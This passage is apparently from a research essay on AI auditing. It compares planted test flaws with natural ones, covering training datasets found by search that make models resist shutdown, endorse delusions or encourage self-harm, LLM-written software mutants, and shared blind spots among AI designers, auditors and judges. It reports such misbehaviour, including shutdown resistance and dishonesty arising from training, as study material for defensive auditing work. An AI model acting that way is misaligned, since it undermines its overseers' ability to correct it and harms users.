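Ye and colleagues also tested whether people could foresee the side effects. They recruited 25 machine-learning researchers, most of them doctoral students, and dropped four who missed an obvious case. The remaining 21 made 168 predictions about 64 datasets. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the strongest models at the time, made predictions for the same datasets. The table shows scores for matching any induced behaviour and for matching the target alone. For comparison, it includes the simple strategy of answering "resists shutdown" every time.

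| | Correct if the dataset induces the named behaviour | Correct only if it is the target |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 50% | 12.5% |
| Always answering "resists shutdown" | 67% | 12.5% |
| Researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

Under the more generous marking, the researchers did slightly worse than someone who answered "resists shutdown" every time without reading anything. The model usually gave that answer when it missed the target, which accounts for most of the extra credit it received under this marking. The comparison on targets alone is therefore more informative, and there the model scored 57% against the researchers' 21%.

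Ye and colleagues chose the 64 datasets partly by how many of their three multiple-choice models had identified the target, so the 57% does not estimate how well GPT-5.6 Sol would do on the whole collection. They took equal numbers of datasets that none, one, two and all three models had got right, which fixed the three models' average accuracy at 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the three, and the 57% comes from running it again with more time to reason.

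Researchers and models tended to find the same datasets difficult. The researchers beat chance by 24 percentage points on datasets that all three models got right, but by only 5 points on those that all three got wrong. (One sentence in the paper appears to swap these groups, but the paper's chart and the rest of its text match the order given here.) Bigger models were not always more accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most expensive of the three, did best on datasets from phantom transfer, but cheaper versions beat it on those from data evolution and dataset policy gradient.

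### New routes to listed behaviours

The search clearly found causes that people had not foreseen. Nobody wrote the winning datasets by hand, and specialists who could see the data could seldom pick the target behaviour from only eight options. But Ye and colleagues had fixed all eight behaviours before the search began, so in the terms used for grades of novelty, the search found *unforeseen routes* to behaviours already on the list. Similarly, walking on its elbows was an unexpected way for the robot to fill a cell that people had already defined.

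Planted-flaw tests would still benefit from including flaws that arise by unforeseen routes, since AuditBench has none that arose indirectly. A model trained on one of these datasets would have such a flaw, and the red team would know what it was.

The main practical difficulty is that the effects are weak. The most natural-looking of the self-harm datasets that fooled all three multiple-choice models consists of everyday advice, such as how to thicken a stew or reconnect a printer. After training on it, the model showed any trace of the behaviour in only 5 of 80 answers, most of them to questions about emotional distress. An auditor who asked ten of the 80 questions would have a roughly even chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, and one who asked about programming would probably never see it. An audit could easily miss this flaw because it is rare, so a miss would not show that the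 auditor had failed to imagine it.

The effects are also somewhat unreliable. Ye and colleagues trained a fresh model on each of 540 datasets from the second release. Only 66% of the datasets met the stricter standard for their target behaviour again, and 75% met the original one. The old and new scores were closely correlated, and the datasets that failed mostly had low scores the first time, so many had probably only just qualified. A red team can avoid this problem by testing each model after training and basing the answer key on the results.

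### Effects that nobody aimed for

The best candidates for unforeseen behaviours are those the search did not target. Ye and colleagues tested the 540 new models for all 18 behaviours on the longer list. Among the datasets that had reproduced their target, 96% also induced at least one other behaviour, and they induced four others on average. Three behaviours appeared in more than half of the datasets: resisting shutdown (71%), endorsing users' delusions (68%) and arguing for racing ahead with AI (56%). Excluding those three, 84% of the datasets still had at least one unplanned effect.

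The researchers suspect that the shutdown result has a mundane explanation. The original model answered questions about being switched off with stock disclaimers, and further training may have made it more willing to engage with such questions. Whatever the explanation, nobody chose these combinations of behaviours. A search for one behaviour regularly produced several more, which the researchers discovered only after building the collection.

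Even so, they could detect an unplanned effect only if it was one of the 18 behaviours for which they had written questions. These effects too are unforeseen routes to listed behaviours. The original list had only eight behaviours and left out two of the three most common effects, endorsing delusions and arguing for faster AI. The tests for the first release could not have recorded those two, however often they occurred in the models trained for it. Ye and colleagues therefore advise treating a dataset's other effects as unknown rather than absent.

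The unplanned effects also make the datasets look more surprising than they are. The multiple-choice models all missed the target on 44% of these 540 datasets. The figure fell to 28% when Ye and colleagues gave credit for naming any behaviour that the dataset induced, because some of the apparent misses were correct predictions of other effects.

The open-ended guesses could in principle lead beyond the list, since the model making them can name any side effect. But the researchers checked those guesses only against the listed behaviours. If the model had predicted that a dataset would cause rhyming, they would have counted the guess as a miss without checking whether the trained model rhymed.

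Data evolution had a budget of about 24,000 training runs for each of the original behaviours, and each resulting model answered only the questions written for that behaviour. Researchers could instead ask these models and the original model a broad range of questions and look for consistent differences. The automated methods that Chowdhury and colleagues used to find strange behaviour in finished models could help, since they search for prompts that trigger it.

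A more ambitious version would build this comparison into the search. As in novelty search, fitness would depend on how much a trained model's answers differ from those of every earlier model, so nobody would have to name a target. The difficulty is again choosing a distance measure. Training that reduces a model to gibberish would score very well, and a measure based on vocabulary might miss a model that had become slightly dishonest but kept its usual tone. Someone would also have to read the answers and decide which differences were flaws. No published search for training data appears to have tried this yet.

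## Are flaws written by language models closer to real faults?

A red team that runs out of ideas for flaws can get as many more as it wants from a language model, but these are useful only if some resemble the flaws that training produces. To check this, researchers would need a large sample of natural flaws, and AI auditing has only a few well-documented cases. Software engineering has thousands, and programmers often keep the faulty code, the repair, and a test that only the repaired code passes. Researchers can therefore measure how closely an artificial fault resembles a real one.

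### Mutants and coupling

Engineers make mutants for the same reason auditors plant flaws in AI models. Engineers want tests that catch real faults, but the set of faults in a program is "usually unknowable" (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014, *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*). So they count how many mutants the tests catch and hope the tests would catch a similar share of real faults.

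Traditional tools make mutants by fixed rules, such as replacing a plus with a minus. Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders of £50 or more, and a rule changes "at least 50" in the shop's program to "more than 50". Only an order of exactly £50 reveals the difference. If the tests include no such order, the mutant survives and the programmers know which test to add. But programmers also make mistakes that no simple rule covers, such as working out the delivery charge before applying a discount code.

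Mutants are a good substitute only if they behave like real faults. Engineers say that a mutant is *coupled* to a real fault if tests that catch one also catch the other. Coupling can be partial. Let $T_m$ be the set of tests that fail on the mutant and $T_b$ the set that fail on the real fault. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, measure the similarity of the two faults with the Ochiai coefficient:

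$$\frac{|T_m \cap T_b|}{\sqrt{|T_m|\times|T_b|}}.$$

The coefficient is 1 if exactly the same tests fail on the mutant and the real fault, and 0 if no test fails on both. If nine tests fail on the mutant, four fail on the real fault and three fail on both, the coefficient is $3/\sqrt{9 \times 4}$, or 0.5.

Rule-based mutants are reasonably good substitutes for real faults. Just and colleagues studied 357 real faults in five open-source programs and found that tests which caught more mutants also tended to catch more real faults, even after allowing for how much of each program the tests ran. But *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023) compared 32,002 mutants made by 31 rules with 144 real faults and found that only about 10% of the mutants were strongly coupled to a real fault. About half of the real faults had no strongly coupled mutant. This share in effect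 measures the designers' limit for those 31 rules, but nobody can calculate the same figure for AuditBench's 14 behaviours.

### Mutants written by language models

Language models do better than rules. In *An Exploratory Study on Using Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (2024), mutants from the best language-model method revealed 91.1% of real faults, against 40.1% to 66.9% for earlier tools. Mutants reveal a real fault if the tests that expose the fault also catch at least one of the mutants. These figures come from a later version of the paper that covers newer models.

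Individual mutants scored lower. At best, 52% of a method's mutants were coupled to the real fault, and no more than 11.8% were exact stand-ins for it. The two results are compatible because a method writes several mutants for each fault. If each mutant independently had a one in five chance of being coupled, there would be an 89% chance that at least one of ten was coupled. A method can therefore raise its share of revealed faults just by writing more mutants. This may be good enough for a red team, since a test can contain many flaws and only some need to be realistic.

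The methods also had help that a red team would lack. The researchers placed the mutants within three lines of the real fault, so the study tested whether a model could guess what went wrong at a known spot, but not whether it could guess where a fault would occur. An AI red team would have similar help if it were told that a model misbehaves when people ask about restaurants and only had to guess how.

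Another worry is that the language models may have read the recorded faults during training. A model that remembers a bug can reproduce it without knowing much about the mistakes programmers make. The researchers checked for mutants that matched a recorded fault exactly, although this check would miss a remembered bug with one variable renamed. They also repeated the comparison on 246 newer faults from a collection called ConDefects:

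| Source of the mutants | Real faults revealed, out of 246 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 208 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 195 | 79% |
| Major, a rule-based tool | 138 | 56% |
| PIT, a rule-based tool | 121 | 49% |

The researchers can't rule out that DeepSeek-V3 was trained on the newer faults too. But GPT-4o revealed 50% more of them than the better rule-based tool did, so memorization is unlikely to explain the whole lead.

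Examples of real faults help language models further. Before asking a model to alter a piece of code, Wang and colleagues searched a collection of 130,000 real bugs for similar code and showed the model what was wrong with it. In one case the retrieved bug was a mix-up of columns and rows, and the model changed a line that counted rows so that it counted columns. They also fine-tuned models on mutants already known to be coupled to real bugs. With both kinds of help, the mutants revealed 92.6% of 1,991 real faults in Java programs, compared with 57.9% and 32.0% for two earlier language-model methods. Even so, the average Ochiai coefficient was only 0.38.

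This success depends on the record of real bugs, which supplied the examples and the basis for scoring. Kiele and colleagues' models needed no such record. They wrote faults to evade tests they could read, but success at this does not show that the faults resemble those programmers make.

### Breaking code on purpose and by accident

A language model can also produce faults by accident. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) set an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 to work on 128 open-source software projects. They told the agent to insert a subtle bug in some runs, and in others to choose a new feature and add it without breaking anything. Whenever the new feature made an existing test fail, they kept the result as an accidental bug.

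A language model then sorted these bugs and bugs from other collections into ten types, such as faulty conditions, missing imports and mishandled files. The accidental bugs were spread more evenly across the types than the deliberate ones, and their proportions were similar to those in two collections based on human programmers' work. Most of the deliberate bugs fell into two types. In one, the program keeps stale or muddled records of its own state. In the other, one part of the program alters data that another part relies on.

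The instructions for deliberate bugs suggested five kinds to try, all involving shared data or data that changes unexpectedly, and the agent mostly produced bugs of those kinds. The model inherited the limits of the people who wrote the list, as the argument from inheritance predicts, so the narrow range of its bugs is weak evidence that language models have a narrow imagination. An open request for bugs might have produced a wider range, but the experiment did not include one.

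Granger, Khati and colleagues (2026) deliberately used such a list. To build *Tricky²*, a collection of programs with human and AI errors, they had two OpenAI models add one bug at a time from a fixed set of five types, such as errors in loops or conditions. They say that the faults language models make naturally would be more realistic but can't be collected on a large scale, partly because it is hard to establish who or what wrote a given piece of code. Sonwane and colleagues' method avoids this problem because the researchers watch the agent make the mistake.

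The accidental bugs differ from real ones in some respects. The average code change behind them was about eleven times as long as the average in SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of real bugs. They were also harder to repair. Claude Sonnet 4 repaired 41% of them, compared with 55% of the deliberate bugs and 64% of those in one of the human collections. This difficulty makes them good practice material, which was the project's purpose, but it also makes them less like real bugs.

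A few of the accidental bugs are hardly bugs. A failed test shows that something changed, but somebody still has to decide whether the change is a fault. One project has a test that fails when someone improves the contrast of its colour schemes, as a reminder to update a file. The agent improved a contrast, the test failed with the message "congrats, you improved a contrast!", and the result went into the collection as a bug. In another case, the agent added a category to a program that generates made-up data, and a test failed because its list of expected categories was out of date.

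### Reviewers miss more accidents than mutants

The way a fault arises also affects how easily reviewers spot it. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, gave 12 AI reviewers chip designs written in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. The reviewers read a specification and one version of the design and, without running it, judged whether it was correct. For 42 designs, Mahmud had a correct version, a version with a real fault and a version with an inserted fault, so the 12 reviewers made 504 judgements on each type of version.

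The twelve reviewers missed 28 of the 504 real faults (5.6%) and 9 of the 504 inserted ones (1.8%). Ten of them missed real faults more often than inserted ones. The reviewers wrongly rejected the correct versions about equally often in the two comparisons, so they were not simply more suspicious when judging the inserted faults. Most of them rarely missed a fault of either kind, but testing the group only on inserted faults would have underestimated its miss rate by a factor of three.

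The "real" faults in these 42 designs are mistakes that language models made while trying to write correct code. The experiment compares them with inserted faults, which came from rules that change a single operator, such as turning "equal" into "not equal". It does not cover faults that a language model designs on request or that a human engineer makes. Mahmud suggests that a swapped operator stands out, whereas a model's own mistake sits inside code that the model wrote to look right.

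Artificial faults can be as hard to find as real ones, or harder. Andrews (2005) found that rule-based mutants resembled real faults, while faults inserted by hand seemed harder to detect. Most planted flaws in AI models are more like the hand-inserted faults, since people choose them individually and often train the model to conceal them. An auditor's score on such flaws could therefore understate, as well as overstate, how well the auditor would find real ones.

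Mahmud also found errors in the answer key. In six of the original 120 pairs of designs, the supposedly faulty version was sound and had failed its test only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six pairs accounted for half of the faults that the reviewers seemed to have missed. Before Mahmud removed these pairs, most reviewers seemed to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from one code-writing model. On the remaining examples, nine of the twelve reviewers missed none.

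### A weakness that experts had missed

A case from cryptography shows a language model thinking of something that specialists had overlooked, which none of these experiments does. HAWK, a method for signing digital documents that was designed to withstand quantum computers, was a candidate for a US government standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's models, found a much faster attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised the work was not a specialist in this type of cryptography and mostly helped the model keep track of its ideas.

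HAWK relies on a *lattice*, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The model found a symmetry of this lattice that nobody had exploited before. For the smallest version of HAWK, this cut the expected number of steps needed to recover a secret key from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers had intended. *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) reports that the HAWK team then withdrew the method from consideration.

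In the terms used for planted flaws, the model found an unknown example of a kind already on the experts' list. Earlier work had proved that anyone who could efficiently find such a symmetry could attack the system, but nobody knew whether the lattice in HAWK had one that could be found efficiently. The result is still impressive, and it is a reason not to assume that a model trained on human writing can find only what people have already found.

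Even in this field, a language model can adopt researchers' belief that there is nothing left to find in an area, and a request for unusual ideas can partly overcome this. When another researcher asked Claude to improve the known attacks on simplified versions of AES, a widely used encryption standard, it at first treated the task as hopeless, writing that AES was "the most-studied block cipher in existence" and that there was nothing easy to find. After the researcher told it that models tend to give up too soon and need prompting, it rewrote its own set-up to search for new ideas. It eventually made the best previous attack on one simplified version 200 to 800 times faster.

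Cryptographers can check an attack like the one on HAWK by running it, because it either recovers the key or fails. The model could therefore try strange ideas and discard those that failed. One of its agents rejected the key idea as infeasible before a second agent made it work. The model found the AES attack in a week, but running that attack would take far too much computation, so two researchers spent nearly a month confirming that it was correct.

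### What carries over to AI behaviour

Language models probably write realistic bugs because they were trained on public code, which is full of mistakes and their fixes. There is no comparable archive of models that went wrong in training. Training data about AI misbehaviour is largely research papers, news reports and fiction, so a language model asked to invent such flaws has much less to draw on. The 91.1% figure from software is therefore a poor guide to how many natural flaws an AI designer would anticipate.

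The results on accidents carry over better, because they concern how a fault arises and don't depend on a large archive. A red team could ask an AI system to prepare training data for some ordinary purpose, such as making a model better at raising money for charity, instead of asking it for a flaw, and then look for anything else that changed. Anthropic's business training contributed to dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7 in much the same way. Unlike the search by Ye and colleagues, this procedure would not select datasets for a behaviour chosen in advance. However, Sonwane and colleagues could use existing tests to detect when something had broken, whereas somebody would have to notice a change in a model's behaviour and decide whether it was unwelcome.

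The lack of an exact check causes a different problem for flaws that an AI system invents. A red team can train an invented flaw into a model and question the model to confirm that the flaw is there, but it can't confirm that ordinary training would ever produce such a flaw. Even if a language model invented a thousand flaws and a well-funded team planted them all, nobody would know which ones an auditor most needs to be able to find.

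Auditors could get some of this information by adapting the idea of coupling. Engineers check whether the tests that catch a mutant also catch a real fault, and auditors could check whether the tools that catch a planted flaw also catch a natural one. They could try the twelve tools in AuditBench on the unexpected behaviour that the WeirdChat collection describes in publicly downloadable models. If mostly the same tools expose both kinds of flaw, success on the planted flaw is some evidence of success on natural ones, but if the tools barely overlap, the planted flaw is a poor substitute, however imaginative it is. Researchers could run this comparison separately on flaws designed by people and by AI systems to see which are more strongly coupled to natural ones.

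The comparison would cover only natural flaws that somebody has noticed. The same limit applies to software, where a bug is recorded only after someone finds it. The best language-model method revealed 91.1% of the faults that programmers had found, but its success rate on undiscovered faults is unknown.

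## Do AI designers share blind spots with people and with each other?

A language model that designs test flaws may share blind spots with the people it replaces, with other language models, or with the AI auditor being tested. If it shares people's blind spots, its list of flaws will mostly repeat theirs. If it shares those of other models, putting more models on the red team will add few new kinds of flaws. If it shares the auditor's, it will mostly plant flaws that the auditor was already going to check for, and the auditor's score will be too high.

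Blind spots that the designer shares with the auditor are the easiest to miss, because the test appears to work normally. In the earlier example of 100 kinds of flaw, two teams each listed 50 kinds on average, and 41 were on both lists. If one team is an AI designer and the other is an AI auditor that catches every flaw it thinks to look for, the auditor catches 41 of the designer's 50 flaws. It scores 82%, but would catch only half of all 100 kinds. If the kinds obscure to the designer were unrelated to those obscure to the auditor, the score would be 50%, matching the auditor's catch rate across all 100 kinds.

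### Choosing the same wrong answer

Nobody appears to have directly measured how often language models overlook the same flaws. Most of the evidence on shared errors comes from exam questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. Excluding questions that either model got right matters because two good models agree most of the time simply by being correct.

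In one collection of 349 models and about 12,000 questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In another collection, of 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

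Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure called CAPA, which covers all the questions and subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone:

$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}.$$

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models' answers match, calculated from the probability each model assigns to each option. Suppose two models each answer a four-option question correctly 80% of the time. If they were independent, they would both be right 64% of the time and match on a wrong answer another 1.3%, so chance agreement is about 65%. If they actually agree 75% of the time, CAPA is about 0.28. A CAPA of zero means the models agree no more than independent models would. Goel and colleagues found that leading models' mistakes grew more similar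 as the models became more capable.

Both calculations assume that independent models would spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. But some wrong options are tempting, and people would choose them too. Part of the measured agreement therefore comes from the questions, just as Eckhardt and Lee's programmers would fail together on hard inputs even if they had nothing else in common.

The main figure in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), a study of forecasting, is misleading, though it seems to show even stronger overlap. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. He subtracted the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) from each forecast to get the error. Across the three pairs of models, the errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. He concluded that the three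 models act as "a single oracle with noise".

However, the same outcome enters both models' errors, which makes the errors correlate even if the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose half of the events happen, and two forecasters pick probabilities at random with a standard deviation of 0.25. The correlation between their errors is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{outcome})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{outcome})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{forecast})} = \frac{0.25}{0.25+0.0625} = 0.8.$$

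So a correlation of about 0.8 is not evidence that the models reason similarly. All three overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared fault.

### When every model fails

Only one member of a red team has to think of a flaw, so the most relevant figure for a team of models is how often they all fail. This corresponds to the common blind spot $c$ in the earlier formula. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 leading models all failed on 16 of 480 questions, or 3.3%. That is far more than you would expect from the correlations between pairs of models, and the gap remained when the researchers kept only one model from each company. Sixteen questions is a small sample, but the result suggests that comparing models two at a time can make a group look more varied than it is.

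The blind spot that models share may still be small. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A majority vote fails if most of the models share a misconception, but a red team could plant flaws that only one model suggested.

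Multiple-choice questions overstate how well a group would do at inventing flaws. If fifteen people guessed at random, at least one would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions. A designer has no list of options from which to guess a flaw it hasn't thought of.

### Do models have the same ideas?

Open-ended requests are closer to a red team's task. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 such requests and collected 50 answers to each from every model. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly wrote that time is a river. In a smaller cluster of answers, time is a weaver.

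A program turned each answer into a list of numbers and scored how similar two lists were. For 79% of the requests, answers from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Answers to unrelated requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2, so the other scores look high by comparison.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that this comparison is too easy. Any two answers to the same request share a subject and usually a similar format, so they will score as more similar than answers about different things. They instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the lowest averages between models. In the current version of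 their paper, Jiang and colleagues say that their reference figure is not a matched baseline.

Some of the effect remains even when the ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8, depending on how Schaeffer and colleagues sorted the ideas. Jiang and colleagues reported two to three times as many, 61%, for pairs of answers to the same request. Neither team has a human comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one but suspected that most of the answers people submitted came from language models. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may simply reflect how people write. But Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett which found that models' responses to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do.

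Rare answers matter more to a red team than average similarity, because the team can throw away repeats. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 newer models, but the answers contained 37 different comparisons, 26 of which appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors. In a set of 2,150 answers from 43 of the models in the original study, the labels covered 144 comparisons. Removing one model that had answered with brainstormed lists reduced this to 78. Asking for long lists therefore looks like an easy way to get rarer ideas, although nobody has tested it on flaws.

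Changing the instructions may make answers more varied in their language without adding many more ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five other wordings, including one that told the model to work out what most language models would say and then do something else. All five increased the spread of answers as measured by the similarity program. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 34%. But the effective number of ideas, which gives common ideas more weight than rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to about 4, and that increase could have been due to chance.

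### Which differences matter?

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, found that differences in the meaning of models' answers would be a poor guide for choosing several models for a red team. They collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to the same 100 open-ended requests, and tested whether differences between two models' answers predicted how often the models would give the same wrong answers on ten unrelated sets of exam questions.

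Their preferred measure uses file compression. If two texts contain similar patterns, a compression program can store them together in little more space than it needs for one. With $C(x)$ as the compressed size of text $x$ and $C(xy)$ as the size of both together, the distance is

$$\frac{C(xy)-\min\{C(x),C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x),C(y)\}}.$$

If each text takes 100 bytes alone and the two take 150 together, the distance is 0.5. The researchers repeated the calculation after shuffling the bytes in each text, and removed the part of the distance that the shuffled texts could account for. The remainder reflects the order of the characters rather than how often each appears.

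They also improved the baseline for shared errors. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly each question drew models towards the same wrong answer. Unlike the earlier measures, this baseline accounts for tempting wrong answers.

Pairs with a greater compression distance shared fewer errors. The average excess agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 in the most similar group of pairs and 0.086 in the most different. Grouping the pairs by difference in meaning instead gave almost equal averages (0.141 and 0.139). After allowing for meaning and ability, the correlation between compression distance and shared failure was modest (-0.216) but negative on all ten sets of questions.

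This result is a lead for red teams to follow up. It depends on the shuffling correction, because the raw compression distance was mildly associated with *more* shared failure. Tieman and Markou also studied only pairs of models, and did not test whether a group chosen this way performs better. Even the most different pairs shared more errors than the baseline predicted.

Knowing which companies made two models is also a weak guide to whether they share blind spots. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) notes that companies train on overlapping public text and sometimes build on the same underlying models. It also reports that when Ron and colleagues combined programs written by different models, reliability improved less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently, and the gain depended heavily on which models they combined.

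### Would people have thought of different flaws?

A brief search found no study that compares the range of failures people propose with the range models propose. The nearest work concerns STPA, a method engineers use to analyse hazards in complex systems. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) had language models carry out parts of such analyses, and they report high accuracy when they tested their approach on real analyses by engineers and researchers. This shows that a model can help with work engineers already do, but not which hazards it would add or miss if it and the engineers each did a full analysis separately.

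Spiro offers indirect evidence that people and models have similar biases. He grouped forecasting questions into five topics and compared how much people and models overestimated the probability of events in each. For questions resolved before ChatGPT's launch, people's and models' overestimates had a correlation of 0.87, which he takes as a sign that models inherited people's biases from their training data. For later questions the correlation was -0.28. Neither figure is reliable, because there were only five topics and the later period had just 60 questions. As in his comparison of models, both sets of errors were also measured against the same outcomes, which could make them correlate even without shared biases.

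In the study of surprising training data, GPT-5.6 Sol predicted the targeted side effects much better than machine-learning researchers did. This suggests that AI designers may have somewhat different blind spots from people. But picking a dataset's effect from eight options is easier than thinking of an effect that nobody has listed.

A direct comparison would be simple to run. People and models would receive the same brief, and judges who did not know who wrote each flaw would sort the flaws into kinds. The important result would be the number of worthwhile kinds that only the models listed. A long list from a model would not be enough, because it might contain hundreds of variants of flattery.

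### When the auditor thinks like the designer

AuditBench used related AI models to help create flaws and to look for them. People chose its 14 behaviours, but for half of the models, Sheshadri and colleagues had a version of Claude Sonnet act out the behaviours to produce example conversations. For Emotional Bond, people decided that the assistant should make users grow attached to it, and Claude supplied the words and tactics. Another Claude model, Haiku 4.5, then investigated the Llama models trained on those conversations. Haiku may more easily recognise a flaw that a related model has acted out.

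Nobody has measured whether this affected the scores. The auditor did worse on the models trained on Claude's conversations than on those trained on invented documents, so there is no obvious sign of an advantage. But the groups differ in too many other ways for the comparison to rule one out.

Such an advantage can occur in translation tests. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write texts, translate all the texts and grade the translations. The researchers then compared the rank each model gave its own translations with the average rank the other two gave them. On translations into English from four languages, including Bemba and Aymara, each model ranked itself first overall. Claude placed itself about half a place higher than the others did, and Gemini and GPT-4.1 more than a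 quarter of a place higher.

Part of the advantage came from writing the test. When an independent program marked the translations, all three models still tended to do better on their own texts, by 0.09 to 0.24 of a place. The instructions had asked for a range of topics, lengths and styles, but each model's texts resembled one another even when their topics differed. Keeping only the most varied quarter of the texts reduced the advantage, and eliminated it for Claude.

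The effect was small when the models wrote in English. Xu and colleagues suggest that a model with a limited command of a language relies on a few patterns of its own, which it handles better than other models do. If so, English-language descriptions of familiar flaws may be fairly safe from this effect. Inventing unfamiliar flaws could be more like writing in Aymara, because models have little material to draw on in both cases, but this is only an analogy.

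Developers could test for this overlap by having two models each design flaws and audit both sets. With invented catch rates, the results might look like this:

| | Flaws designed by model A | Flaws designed by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A as auditor | 60% | 45% |
| Model B as auditor | 40% | 50% |

The two models catch 55% of their own flaws on average and 42.5% of each other's, so designing a flaw raises a model's chance of catching it by 12.5 percentage points. Model A is the better auditor overall, but this does not affect the comparison because its results count equally in both averages. The comparison would miss any blind spot the models share, since neither would plant or look for flaws of that kind.

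Blind spots may also overlap when AI judges mark the audits. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after accounting for accuracy. A Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model right 67% of the time, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). Those judges had no answer key. AuditBench gives its marking model a description of the planted flaw, which should reduce the problem, but no such description exists when an auditor reports something that nobody planted.

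A panel of judges helps less than its size suggests. If $n$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the panel is worth about

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 AI judges to check product descriptions, found an average correlation of 0.36, so the panel was worth about 2.6 judges. Correlations were lower between model families than within them, but only 0.34 against 0.53. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven families were worth about two. Nor can the developer find a common error by looking for disagreement. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that, without further assumptions, the judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that affects all of them. The developer needs some answers from outside the panel, such as flaws that users have already found.

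### If AI does the rest of the research too

The same problem could spread if AI agents design the flaws, build the auditors and interpret the results. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that this could make a dangerous model look safe even if none of the agents is trying to deceive anyone. Developers judge a new model by combining many pieces of evidence, which may all be wrong for the same reason.

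Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of wrongly finding a model safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and every study is wrong if it is false, the chance is at least 10%. Adding more studies that rely on the same assumption would not reduce the chance below 10%.

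Bowkis and colleagues accept that human researchers also share biases. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) tentatively concludes that many existing safety techniques, which people devised, can fail under the same conditions. Bowkis and colleagues expect shared biases to be a bigger problem in research done by AI because copies of a model have the same weights and training, but they do not measure the difference. The exam results make their concern plausible but do not show how large the effect would be in research.

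The best reply is Carlsmith's earlier argument, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), that much of this work looks like ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Human reviewers can check an experiment without having thought of the idea it tests. Bowkis and colleagues respond to this kind of argument by noting that science often corrects its mistakes through repeated trial and error, whereas releasing a dangerous model could do serious harm before anyone learns of the mistake.

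Carlsmith's argument works well for the flaws on an AI designer's list, because people can question a model to confirm that it has the planted flaw and check whether the auditor found it. The argument works less well for flaws missing from the list, because a reviewer can approve every experiment without noticing that a kind of flaw is absent. Some of those omissions are discovered safely, as the goblins were, but a developer can't rely on that for a flaw that does serious damage the first time it appears.

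Bowkis and colleagues also predict that AI agents will make mistakes unlike human ones. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the target model that it is being tested. They see this as a danger because human reviewers may not think to look for such mistakes. But if models also overlook different flaws from people, a red team with both will cover more kinds of flaws than one with only people or only models.

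## Does a wider set of planted flaws help find flaws of other kinds?

No list of test flaws will ever be complete, however many red teams, searches and AI systems add to it. A longer list would be much more useful if auditing tools developed on it also got better at finding flaws that aren't on it. Researchers can measure this by training a tool on some kinds of flaw and testing it on others.

### A model that describes its own flaw

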